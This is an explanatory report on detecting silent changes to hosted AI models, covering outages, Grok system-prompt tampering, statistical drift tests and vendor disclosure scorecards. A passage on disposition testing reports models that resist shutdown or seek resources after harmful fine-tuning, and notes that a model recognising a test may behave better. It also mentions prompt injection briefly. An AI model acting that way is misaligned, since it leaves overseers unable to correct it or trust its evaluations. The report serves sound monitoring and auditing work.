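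Engineers first suspected an attack. Cloudflare was changing the permissions on its database machines gradually, so for a while some of the files were good and others bad, and the network kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's systems, also went down by coincidence. At 14:24 the engineers stopped producing new files, then sent out an old one that they knew worked. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, about three hours after the first errors.

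Some customers were still on an older version of Cloudflare's traffic software. They saw no errors, but every request got a bot score of zero. Websites with rules to block bots would therefore have turned away many real visitors.

Cloudflare already released its software in stages, starting with its own staff, but it sent configuration changes everywhere within seconds. On 5 December 2025, another instant change broke 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes. This time the company was trying to protect customers from a newly found vulnerability in React, a popular web framework. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) calls such speed often useful but "rarely necessary".

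By May 2026, Cloudflare had extended gradual release and automatic rollback to configuration changes for the products that handle customer traffic. Its software now keeps using the old configuration file if it can't read a new one. Some services also run as separate copies for different groups of customers, so a bad change reaches a small share of free customers first.

### From crashes to wrong answers

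Both companies were more careful with software than with the rules and settings that controlled it. AI vendors can make the same mistake with system prompts, safety classifiers and routing, which they can change much faster than a model's weights. A good record is also weak evidence that the next change is safe. CrowdStrike's four earlier releases were harmless because none of their rules used the field that contained the fault.

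A vendor of a hosted model can reverse a faulty change more easily than CrowdStrike could, because a rollback takes effect from the next request and nobody has to repair a customer's computer. But the vendor can't recall an email that an assistant has sent or undo the assistant's changes to code. The vendor may also take much longer to notice the fault. CrowdStrike withdrew its rules in 78 minutes because computers were crashing, whereas Anthropic took 30 days to begin fixing its routing bug in 2025. A faulty hosted model often behaves more like Cloudflare's older software, which kept running but gave wrong scores.

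A change in a model's behaviour also does less uniform damage than an outage. The tests of successive GPT models showed that one update can make a product worse and improve another that has a different prompt. The correlation between products' failures is therefore usually well below 1 when a model's behaviour changes, but close to 1 when the model becomes unavailable. When Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, every product that called it lost it the same evening.

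### Changes that nobody approved

Central control of a model lets any employee with access to the right file change its behaviour for everyone. xAI, the company behind Grok, blamed employees for two incidents in 2025 and a faulty update for a third.

In February 2025, users found an instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports that xAI reversed the change once people pointed it out. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone. He argued that the system had worked, because users could read the prompt.

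Early on 14 May, somebody at xAI changed Grok's prompt to make it give a particular answer on a political topic. Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to posts about baseball, video games and a dog show. xAI said that the change had broken its policies and that its review process for prompts "was circumvented" (Bloomberg Law, *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches*, 2025). The explanation came nearly two days after the change (Newsday, 2025). xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub and to stop employees from changing them without review. It also promised a 24-hour monitoring team (The Decoder, *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses*, 2025).

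Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler after an update on 7 July. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports xAI's explanation that the update, made to other code, added a set of old instructions to those Grok received. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot. Staff tested the instructions separately and blamed three passages, which told Grok to match the tone of a post, reply like a human, and not be afraid of offending people who are politically correct.

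The faulty update may not be the whole explanation. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that xAI had updated the published prompt a few days earlier to tell Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims. xAI changed these instructions often. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) reproduces several edits made to one Grok prompt within a week.

The July incident was also an early test of xAI's promises. Willison's *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* reports that the published prompts didn't include the instruction about political correctness that xAI had blamed. xAI was updating the GitHub page by hand, and Willison suggested publishing each prompt automatically when it goes live. A second reviewer for the prompt file might not have prevented the incident, because the instructions came from elsewhere in the code. To catch them, xAI would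 have had to check the complete text that the model received.

Still, xAI discloses more about its system prompts than some of its competitors do. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) lists published prompts for several versions of Grok and finds that DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba disclose none for their leading models.

Publishing the prompt can't reveal changes made by other means. In tests in April 2025, Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as leading sources of misinformation, although xAI said the prompt was the same. The Decoder suggests that xAI may have trained the model further or adjusted its output probabilities.

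A less conspicuous change followed in November. Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, asked chatbots to rate the scientific credibility of an ethnonationalist argument from 0 to 100. In late October and early November, scores from Grok 4's website ranged from 10 to 92 and averaged 33. Between 8 and 11 November, they were all between 70 and 75. Scores through the API averaged 24.8 in both periods. On 7 November, Musk had reposted a message about an update to Grok's system prompts, but the researchers found no official record of a change.

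These first two rounds of tests were exploratory, and the researchers can't say what caused the shift. But the website's scores moved far more than the API's, so a product maker testing Grok through the API would have missed the change. Users noticed the May fault within hours because Grok kept changing the subject, but a higher score for a dubious argument looks like an ordinary answer. The researchers found the shift only because they had asked the same question many times.

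### Different models, the same mistakes

Tillhelp could keep another vendor's model in reserve. That would help if the first vendor had an outage or released a bad update, because the reserve model would not change at the same moment. It would help less with mistakes that both models already make.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. Customers who all choose the best model available may therefore get less variety than the number of vendors suggests.

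The researchers also simulated 20 employers choosing from the same applicants. Each employer used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the employers had chosen at random, that share would have been about 0.3%. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so not every shared rejection was an error.

Forecasting studies give similar results. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, though some of the models may have seen some of the answers in training. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model. By the variance formula, ten copies with that correlation are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, or 10/(1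 + 9 × 0.68).

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that such figures depend on what counts as independent. Suppose two models each get 90% of easy questions right and 10% of hard ones, and a test contains equal numbers of both. Each model scores 50%, so a simple calculation predicts that they will be right or wrong together half the time. The actual figure is 82%, even if neither influences the other, because the same questions are hard for both. Kim and colleagues' main measure is less affected, since it counts only cases where both models fail, but models can still agree because some wrong answers are more tempting than others.

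Products built on one model don't necessarily share all its errors. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) studied systems that are now old. It found that sharing training data reliably made outcomes more similar, but the effect of sharing a model depended on how developers had adapted it.

### One repair for everyone

Researchers use the term *algorithmic monoculture* for many organisations relying on the same algorithm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows mathematically that this can make a group's decisions worse overall, even if the shared algorithm is more accurate than any member's alternative and never fails suddenly. Separate algorithms make different mistakes, and a group that shares one algorithm loses that variety.

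Raghavan has since co-written a partial defence, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026). They accept that variety has value, but argue that one algorithm combining several others could keep much of it, if anyone can build it. They also argue that a shared hiring algorithm needn't leave more people without work, because the number of jobs is the same. The second argument doesn't extend to product faults. When one candidate loses a job, another gets it, but when an assistant gives a thousand shops the wrong refund policy, no one else necessarily benefits.

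Hedden and Raghavan suggest that bias may be easier to detect and remove when all the outcomes come from one algorithm, and their point about repair does apply here. Cloudflare restored most of its traffic with a single old file, and all its customers benefited from the months of engineering that followed. Few companies of Tillhelp's size could afford such work.

Suppose each model has a 1% chance of developing a fault in a given year, and a vendor can repair its model in one day, while a small company running its own model needs ten. If a thousand products run separate models with independent faults, an average of ten will fail each year, losing 10 × 10 = 100 days of service in total. If they all share the vendor's model, the average loss is 1% × 1,000 × 1 = 10 days. Central control is therefore better on average, unless each lost day does more than ten times as much damage when every product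 fails at once. That could happen if the products were one another's backups, or if they all sent their customers to the same few human support centres.

A vendor can release routine changes slowly and still keep most of this advantage, because it can still roll them back quickly. Urgent changes are harder to handle this way. Cloudflare's December outage came from an attempt to protect customers quickly, so a slow-release policy that exempted security work would have let that change through.

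Fast repair also depends on who can reach the controls. During the outages, Cloudflare's security systems kept some engineers from the tools they needed, and only a handful of people had emergency access. Cloudflare has since created backup access for 18 key services, and more than 200 staff took part in a drill in April 2026. But wider emergency access lets more people make unapproved changes like those at xAI. A vendor could reduce that risk by limiting most emergency staff to restoring versions that have already passed review.

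## How can a customer or researcher tell that a hosted model has changed?

Tillhelp can't inspect the vendor's servers, so it has to infer a change from the model's answers. Because a model often words the same reply differently each time, Tillhelp needs a set of answers from before the suspected change and another from after it, not just one of each. It then has to decide whether the answers differ more between the two sets than within them.

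A customer or researcher can check for a change with a *two-sample test*, which compares a sample of the model's original answers to a fixed set of prompts with a sample of its current answers. The tester starts by assuming that both samples come from the same probability distribution, and rejects that assumption only if two samples from a single distribution would rarely differ so much. The original answers can come from the same service at an earlier date or, if the developer has published the weights, from a copy that the tester runs.

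### Repeated benchmarks and model equality testing

The obvious way to detect a change is to run the same benchmark regularly and compare the scores, but this is expensive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that DailyBench, a project that tested five models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

A score also leaves out most of the information in an answer. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared two versions of a Llama model that both scored below 10% on a coding test, though one wrote incorrect code and the other wrote nonsense.

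Gao and colleagues therefore compare the text itself. In their main experiments, they asked models to continue 25 passages from Wikipedia and collected about ten answers per passage from each source. They then counted the positions at which two answers to the same prompt had the same token:

Distance = average matches within the first set + average matches within the second set − 2 × average matches between the sets

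Suppose answers collected before the suspected change match one another at 30 positions on average, answers collected after it match one another at 32, and an answer from before matches one from after at 25. The distance is 30 + 32 − (2 × 25) = 12. If the model had not changed, all three averages would be about the same and the distance would be close to zero. To decide whether 12 is large, the tester compares it with the distances between pairs of samples from a single model.

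Gao and colleagues tried this on models they had quantized or *watermarked* (given a hidden statistical pattern in their text). With ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4%. It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights. It also detected, from the Wikipedia continuations alone, that a model had been fine-tuned on computer code, so a tester doesn't necessarily have to guess which subject a vendor has fine-tuned the model on.

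In summer 2024, the researchers tested 31 *endpoints*, each one model as served by one company. Eleven differed from the Llama weights Meta had published, and each audit cost less than $1. On the Wikipedia task, Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. The test can't distinguish quantization from a faulty setting, so it doesn't show that any host meant to mislead its customers. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, but the researchers say they shared nothing with any of the companies before publication.

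### Log-probability tracking

A *log probability*, or *logprob*, is the natural logarithm of the probability a model gives a token, so a probability of 60% becomes −0.51. Some APIs return the logprobs of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens along with the answer.

A customer can learn much more from logprobs than from the text alone. Suppose the probability that an answer starts with "Yes" falls from 60% to 50%. By the sample-size formula for vendors' tests, a customer who sees only the text needs about 385 answers from each version for an 80% chance of detecting the change, while one who sees the logprobs may need only a few.

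Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the logprobs. Identical requests give slightly different values, partly because servers process each request in a batch with others. The researchers therefore average several requests from each period and calculate:

S = (1/n) × Σ |average logprob of token *i* before − average logprob of token *i* after|

Here n is the number of different tokens that appear in the results. If a token is missing from one response, they give it the lowest logprob in that response. Suppose there are two tokens and four requests from each period:

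| | Logprobs of "Yes" | Average | Logprobs of "No" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | −0.50, −0.51, −0.51, −0.52 | −0.51 | −1.19, −1.20, −1.20, −1.21 | −1.20 |
| After | −0.68, −0.69, −0.69, −0.70 | −0.69 | −0.91, −0.92, −0.92, −0.93 | −0.92 |

The averages differ by 0.18 for "Yes" and 0.28 for "No", so S = (0.18 + 0.28)/2 = 0.23.

A *permutation test* shows whether chance could explain that value. The tester mixes the eight responses, splits them into two groups of four in all 70 possible ways, and recalculates S each time. Only the original split and its mirror image give a value as high as 0.23, because swapping even one response between the groups roughly halves S. The probability of such a high value by chance is therefore 2/70, or about 2.9%. At a significance level of 5%, the tester would conclude that something had changed. Larger samples can be split in too many ways to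 try them all, so the researchers use random splits.

To compare detection methods, the researchers made 58 altered versions of each of five small open models by fine-tuning them, deleting weights or adding random noise. They scored each method by the *area under the ROC curve*, which is the probability that the method gives a higher reading for a randomly chosen changed model than for an unchanged one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1.

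| Method | Area under the ROC curve | 95% confidence interval | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | 0.864 to 0.958 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions from the MMLU benchmark | 0.878 | 0.802 to 0.944 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | 0.612 to 0.731 | $146 |

The costs assume one round of requests an hour at GPT-4.1's prices. The intervals for the first two methods overlap, so the large difference in cost is better established than the difference in overall accuracy. But log-probability tracking was much better at finding small changes. It reliably detected the removal of about 0.1% of a model's weights, whereas about 6% had to be removed for the algebra questions to detect the change reliably, and about half for model equality testing. All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that changes a model very little.

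Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months. With hourly tests, a 5% false alarm rate would produce about 438 false alarms per endpoint in a year. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats such monitoring as a choice of alarm threshold that should control false alarms but still detect real changes quickly. Chauvin's team chose a very strict threshold. They compared each 24 hours of responses with the previous 24, and recorded a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

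The researchers found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. This is partly because most of the endpoints served such models, but the rate was also higher for their hosts, at about 1.1 suspected changes per endpoint per year, compared with about 0.3 for OpenAI, Azure and xAI together. The researchers found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which supports OpenAI's statement that it doesn't change pinned models, at least for those months.

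Nobody has confirmed what the 37 changes were. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details. Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

Detecting a change does not show what caused it or whether it matters. New weights and a new chip can both shift the logprobs. At one host, Chutes, the text of the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change to the tokenizer. The method can also miss changes that matter. A prompt of "x" is unlikely to trigger a safety classifier, so a vendor could start blocking many of Tillhelp's real requests without affecting the measurement. A routing fault that affects 1 request in 100 would barely move the average.

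Most endpoints don't support the method. Of the 710 endpoints Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, only 164 (23%) returned logprobs. Access can also become more restricted. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which makes each check more expensive.

### Detecting a change from text alone

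In February 2026, some of the same researchers published a method that needs only the model's text output. It uses *border inputs*, prompts for which two tokens are almost tied as the most likely first token. At a temperature of zero, a model should always choose the most likely token, but when two are nearly tied it can alternate between them. Even a tiny change to the model can settle the tie.

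The tester first sends many very short prompts three times each and keeps those whose answers don't all start with the same token. Chauvin and colleagues used five such prompts for each model and recorded 50 answers to each as a reference. In every later check, the tester sends each prompt three times. If an unchanged model is equally likely to start its answer to a prompt with either of two tokens, all three answers will start with the same token a quarter of the time. The chance of this happening for all five prompts is (1/4)⁵, or about 0.1%, if the answers are independent. So if each of the five prompts produces only one first token in a check, the model has almost certainly changed.

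On altered versions of nine open models, the method scored 0.9 for $2.20 a year. At that price, the next-best method that used only text was model equality testing at a temperature of zero, which scored 0.61. It reached 0.88 at $67 a year. It had scored only 0.670 in the earlier study, so its performance depends heavily on the settings and on which changes the tester wants to find.

The researchers found border inputs on 73% to 78% of 131 commercial endpoints, depending on how hard they searched. They also monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's own changelog corroborates one of these, showing that the company had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model twice the size.

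The method is less proven on the most capable models. The researchers chose endpoints that cost no more than $0.50 per million tokens on average, and some newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, don't let customers set the temperature. The method also can't work cheaply when a model reasons before answering and the API hides that reasoning. In *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, Chauvin asks providers to return logprobs and to disclose every change to their models or infrastructure.

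*What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) points out that tracking border inputs can't show which model was running when monitoring began. A customer who suspects that a host has been serving the wrong model from the start needs an authentic copy to compare it with. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* proposes a test that makes this comparison, but the customer must be able to run the authentic model's weights.

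### Measuring a change in disposition

A customer may want to know whether a model has become less safe, as well as whether it has changed. In October 2026, Kaplan designed a test for this that measures *disposition*, meaning stable tendencies such as refusing dangerous requests, accepting shutdown, and not seeking more resources than a task needs.

Kaplan wrote 30 questions for each of the last two tendencies and used six paraphrases of every question. For dangerous requests, he took 35 questions from a public benchmark. Another AI model classified each answer as aligned or not. He measured drift as the difference in the share of aligned answers between two versions. The classifier made some mistakes, but these largely cancel out if it makes the same ones for both versions.

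Kaplan first compared each model with itself. On the resource-seeking questions, 2 of 40 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, as expected by chance. He then tested models he had fine-tuned on medical advice with different shares of harmful answers. The smallest changes the test could reliably detect were about 3 to 11 percentage points in resource-seeking and acceptance of shutdown, and 11 to 23 points in responses to dangerous requests. Most of the noise came from the models, so more questions would have improved the test more than a better classifier.

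In one model's training data, 75% of the answers were harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its share of aligned answers on resource-seeking was only 1.2 points lower than that of a model trained on correct advice, a difference within the noise. With reasoning switched off, the same weights scored 30 points lower. So if Tillhelp turns reasoning off to make its drafts faster, it can't rely on a safety test done with reasoning on.

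Only one of Kaplan's two models could reason, so this result comes from a single small model. The questions also looked like test questions, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with a real user.

### What a product maker can do

The most useful test for Tillhelp is whether the model still does the work Tillhelp needs. Chishti and colleagues propose that product makers write down what the model must do, group their test cases by the kind of damage a failure would cause, and set a pass mark for each group. If a new version misses any pass mark, an automatic check blocks its adoption until somebody reviews the result. In their example of a programming assistant, database code must pass more than 95% of its tests, all structured output must have the right format, and no code may fail a security test.

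Tillhelp could have separate groups of tests for refund amounts that its server can read, promises that break a shop's policy, and missing return addresses. A requirement of no failures means little unless it also specifies the number of tests. If 1% of drafts broke the policy, there would still be about a 5% chance that 300 independent tests all passed, and a 74% chance that 30 did. Chishti and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their pass marks by intuition, and that nobody yet has a principled way to set them or to decide how often to repeat each test.

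The best evidence on repeated testing comes from Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*. They put 900 public test questions to each of three models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) 50 times, collecting 135,000 answers. They compared each pair of models on three benchmarks, making nine comparisons. Average scores rose in six, so a product maker that checked only the average would have accepted those upgrades, even though between 4.4% and 8.3% of questions had become reliably harder for the newer model.

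Running each test once is a poor way to find such regressions. Xu and Wu picked one of the 50 answers at random for each model and question. These single answers went from right to wrong in 175 cases, but only 87 of those were reliable regressions. Testing this way also missed 115 of the 202 reliable regressions.

Tillhelp may not be able to afford fifty repetitions of every test, but it could repeat its most important ones. If the old version passes a test ten times out of ten, the new version has to fail at least five times out of ten for the difference to be statistically significant at the 5% level. If Tillhelp checked hundreds of tests this way, it would need a stricter level, because some tests would show a significant difference by chance.

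The pass marks also depend on the code that reads the answers. On an instruction-following benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 when the scoring required the exact format, but only 0.04 points below when it allowed small differences. If Tillhelp made its parser more tolerant, it could avoid much of that kind of regression without changing the model or the prompt.

An adoption check can only block a change that Tillhelp controls, such as a move from one snapshot to another. If the vendor changes a classifier or a router without changing the model's name, Tillhelp finds out afterwards. It can still run a small part of its test suite every day, after checking that its contract doesn't restrict benchmarking. If the results get worse, it can change the prompt, use another host or send drafts to staff for review.

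Good logs make a fault easier to trace. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) recommends naming a fixed version in the code and recording it with the other details of each run. Tillhelp should also record the date and time, the host, the settings, its own prompt version, and the model name the API returns. If it also saved the full request and answer, it could later resend the request and see whether the model still responds the same way. Without those records, it couldn't rule out its own prompt edit as the cause of a fault.

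### Repeating research on hosted models

Researchers have the same problem over longer periods. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked language models how much to invest in a startup, changing only the founder's name, pronouns and university. Facchini sent the same 5,400 requests to the pinned snapshot gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 in September 2025 and again a year later.

The advantage of attending an elite university fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and the advantage of a French name over a White American one fell from 0.30 to zero. Taken together, the study's nine effects changed more than chance would readily explain (p = 0.005), although no single change passed the strictest statistical test. A third run, five weeks after the second, gave results much like the second.

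This is moderately strong evidence that something behind the name had changed, but it doesn't show that OpenAI altered the weights. The first run also didn't record the model name the API returned, so the only evidence that GPT-4.1 answered those requests is the code Facchini saved.

Researchers who use hosted models to label data can check for such changes as they work. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends keeping a fixed set of items with known labels and running it again whenever the provider, version or settings change. If agreement with the known labels falls substantially, the paper advises pausing or returning to the old configuration. For long studies, it also suggests scheduled checks, for example every three months.

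Readers of a published paper also need a way to check whether the hosted model it used has changed. In 2026, the position paper *ICML Should Treat Hosted LLM APIs as Versioned Dependencies* proposed that ICML, a leading machine learning conference, require a *drift audit* from papers whose main claims depend on hosted models. Each paper would include a few tests of behaviour that should stay constant, such as the format of an answer or a refusal. It would also include a machine-readable record of how the researchers obtained their results and a script to rerun the tests.

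Such an audit would help readers tell a change in the model from a mistake in the original research. It wouldn't recover the old behaviour, so researchers should also publish the answers they collected, as Xu and Wu did. Other people can then check the scoring without calling the model. The script works only while the model is available. Of the four models Facchini tested in 2025, three were no longer available in the same way a year later. One of the three was DeepSeek-V3.1, whose weights are published, so a researcher with enough hardware could still run it.

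## Can a published safety evaluation be tied to the model being served?

External tests can show that a hosted model has changed, but not whether it is the model the vendor evaluated for safety. Suppose a large retailer asks Tillhelp whether its assistant is safe. Tillhelp forwards the vendor's system card, which reports that 99% of the model's answers to a set of risky prompts complied with the vendor's content policy. The retailer still needs to know whether the model now drafting its replies is the one that got that score.

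A *chain of custody* is a checkable link from a published evaluation to the exact system being served. Abraham and Bucknall argue that an outsider must be able to connect the model identifier the API returns, the version the vendor evaluated, and the content policy in force. The policy matters because vendors score answers against it. If 990 of 1,000 answers comply, the score is 99%. If the vendor then bans advice on doses of medicine, and 30 of those 990 answers contain such advice, the same 1,000 answers score 96%.

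### The Silent Updates Scorecard

In August 2026, Abraham and Bucknall published the Silent Updates Scorecard, which has 29 questions about what vendors disclose. They applied it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21, and asked four other questions about seven hosts. They relied on public documents, terms of service and ordinary API access, and used archived web pages to see what vendors had disclosed up to a year earlier.

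The vendors averaged 16.4 points out of 37, or 44.4%. Meta scored lowest with 8 and OpenAI highest with 23. Some of the individual answers are more informative than the totals:

| What the vendor provides | Vendors |
|---|---|
| Model identifiers with a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| A changelog | 8 of 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Safety comparisons between successive versions | 6 of 9 |
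| A documented identifier that customers can pin | 5 of 9 |
| A list of the snapshots its aliases point to | 2 of 9 |
| Changelog entries that flag safety-relevant changes | 2 of 9 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact snapshot | 1 of 9 (Anthropic, in part) |
| A way for outsiders to verify that the served model is the evaluated one | 0 of 9 |
| A content policy tied to particular model versions | 0 of 9 |

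Most of these vendors test their models and publish the results, but they don't provide a way to connect those results to the model that answers a request. Chatbots are even harder to trace. Seven of the nine vendors run one, and none discloses which snapshot it uses.

The score of zero for content policies seems harsh. A vendor can reasonably have one policy for all its models. An outsider could still match the policy to an evaluation if the vendor dated each revision and said which one it had tested against.

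In Abraham and Bucknall's study, one person did all the scoring, and a co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score the vendors independently. A larger survey suggests that this method can miss disclosures. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) had two people score each of 13 companies on 100 indicators, then invited the companies to respond. Scores rose by an average of 9.7 points after companies corrected, clarified or added to the record. Abraham and Bucknall describe no such round of replies, although they did search for counterexamples wherever every vendor had scored zero. Their finding that no vendor offers a complete chain is therefore more reliable than any single vendor's total.

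Some of the paper's own counts also disagree:

- The text says that four of nine vendors document changes in the behaviour of existing versions, but the score next to it is 3 out of 9.
- OpenAI ranks first with 62.2%, although Cohere has 62.9%, because two questions did not apply to Cohere. The paper later calls Cohere the highest scorer.
- The 44.4% average divides every vendor's points by 37, although the maximum for Cohere and AI21 was 35. The average of the nine listed percentages is 45.0%.
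- Anthropic gets a full point for naming the evaluated snapshot, which the text calls partial.
- Bedrock, Azure, Vertex AI and Groq each score three out of four without disclosing numerical precision. They must therefore have earned the point for "immutable deployment identifiers or content-hashed deployments", yet the text says no host except Replicate offers anything equivalent to its hashed versions.

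These slips make little difference to the main finding. A more important problem is that the paper uses two standards for linking a served model to a published evaluation. Under the scorecard's standard, an outsider must be able to match the two using public information. The discussion's standard requires proof that the weights, system prompt and classifiers are the same as those evaluated. No vendor meets the second standard, but Anthropic arguably meets the first for some models.

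### From an API response to a system card

In Abraham and Bucknall's example, an auditor sends a request to OpenAI's API and gets an answer from the snapshot gpt-5-2025-08-07. The GPT-5 system card has detailed safety scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but doesn't identify the snapshot that produced them. OpenAI's usage policies cover the whole service and aren't tied to a snapshot either.

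The auditor could infer that the snapshot is probably gpt-5-thinking, because OpenAI published the card on 7 August 2025, the date in the snapshot's name, and says in it that the API provides the thinking model. But the auditor can't tell whether the scores came from that exact snapshot or from a slightly earlier candidate.

The faster model in ChatGPT, gpt-5-main, is harder to trace. OpenAI reported that it did worse than GPT-4o on threatening hate speech and had regressed at putting system instructions above a user's. OpenAI promised improvements. Any improvement would make the published scores out of date, and the label "gpt-5-main" would not show whether a user had the model from before or after the change.

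OpenAI came closer to a usable link that October, when it published an addendum to the card comparing the 15 August version of ChatGPT's default model with the 3 October update. ChatGPT users can match those results to when they used the model, but product makers still can't match them to an API identifier. The 15 August version is also dated eight days after the original card, so the card's scores may already have been out of date by then.

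OpenAI still identified models by label in later system cards. For GPT-5.1, OpenAI repeated its safety tests and disclosed that the thinking model had become worse at handling self-harm prompts with images. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) calls the model "gpt-5.4-thinking" and estimates that 99.9534% of the model's outputs would comply with OpenAI's harassment policy, which leaves about 47 violations in every 100,000. That figure measures the model without OpenAI's other safeguards. Customers use the model and its safeguards together, so even if the figure could be tied to the exact weights being served, it would cover only part of what they receive.

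An auditor can establish more from Anthropic's documents. The identifier claude-opus-4-7 denotes one fixed snapshot, and Anthropic says in the Opus 4.7 system card that it ran its evaluations on the final released snapshot. Anthropic also has a public page where readers can choose a model and find a summary of its safety results and a link to the system card (Anthropic, 2026). If the API response identifies Opus 4.7 as the model that wrote a draft, Tillhelp can find the right evaluation.

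Some results in the Opus 4.7 card still don't describe the model that customers use. According to Abraham and Bucknall, for certain dangerous capabilities Anthropic reports the highest score among several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards. That makes sense for a worst-case estimate, but an outsider who tested the released model shouldn't expect the same score. The identifier also doesn't cover the infrastructure around the model, and Anthropic names a change there as the most likely cause if a model's behaviour changes while its identifier stays the same.

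### What earns a point for a changelog

In the Transparency Index, companies disclosed little about how people use their models and what effects the models have, but more about model updates. Wan and colleagues gave all 13 companies the point for a changelog. The companies averaged 69% on the questions about releases, compared with 25% on usage data and 29% on impact. Abraham and Bucknall cite the index as evidence that disclosure after release is one of the weakest areas, but these scores don't support that claim for model updates.

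The two studies have different requirements. To earn the Index's point, a company must publish "a version-by-version record of new features, fixes, or performance improvements", according to Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, one of the score sheets behind the Index. OpenAI earned it with a page of dated release notes. A company that announced every launch but never mentioned a change to an existing model could probably earn it too. The Scorecard covers such changes separately, and only three or four of its nine vendors document them.

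Wan and colleagues also found that six companies had no published protocol for naming, updating and retiring versions. Four of them (DeepSeek, Meta, Mistral and xAI) have versioned identifiers, according to the Scorecard. Their customers could see a version in the model's name without knowing what the company promised about it.

The Index's 100 indicators cover whether outsiders could repeat an evaluation, but not whether they can match it to the served model. Only IBM had published enough for anyone to reproduce its tests of risk, so at most companies an auditor who knew the exact snapshot still couldn't run the same test on it.

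### Contract terms and reasons for secrecy

Outsiders can run their own tests, but contracts may discourage them. Abraham and Bucknall find restrictions at six of the nine vendors. Cohere's terms explicitly forbid using the service for benchmarking. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI restrict use of their services for competing products, and could try to apply those terms to benchmarking. Together AI, a host, also bans "competitive analysis or benchmarking".

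The count of six therefore includes one explicit ban and five clauses whose effect on benchmarking is uncertain. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in July 2025 under a competing-product clause, and Abraham and Bucknall say press reports mentioned benchmarking among the concerns. OpenAI is a direct rival, so the case is weak evidence of how a vendor would treat a university or a customer like Tillhelp. Researchers such as Xu and Wu have published large tests of OpenAI's models despite its terms, but a cautious company's lawyers might still advise against publishing results.

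Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal *safe harbour* that would protect benchmarking done in good faith for governance, auditing or academic research. Testers might have to disclose their methods, notify the vendor and have no commercial purpose. The ban on commercial purposes could exclude Tillhelp, which tests the model in order to sell a product. A rule that protected any customer checking the service it pays for would be more useful to product makers.

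Vendors also have reasons to keep some tests and some details of their defences private. Anthropic withholds some tests because they contain dangerous information and to keep them out of training data, according to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*. A model that had seen the questions during training could score well without being safer. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI leaves out some of its defences against *prompt injection*, an attack that hides instructions in a web page or email for the model to follow. A full description would help attackers look for gaps.

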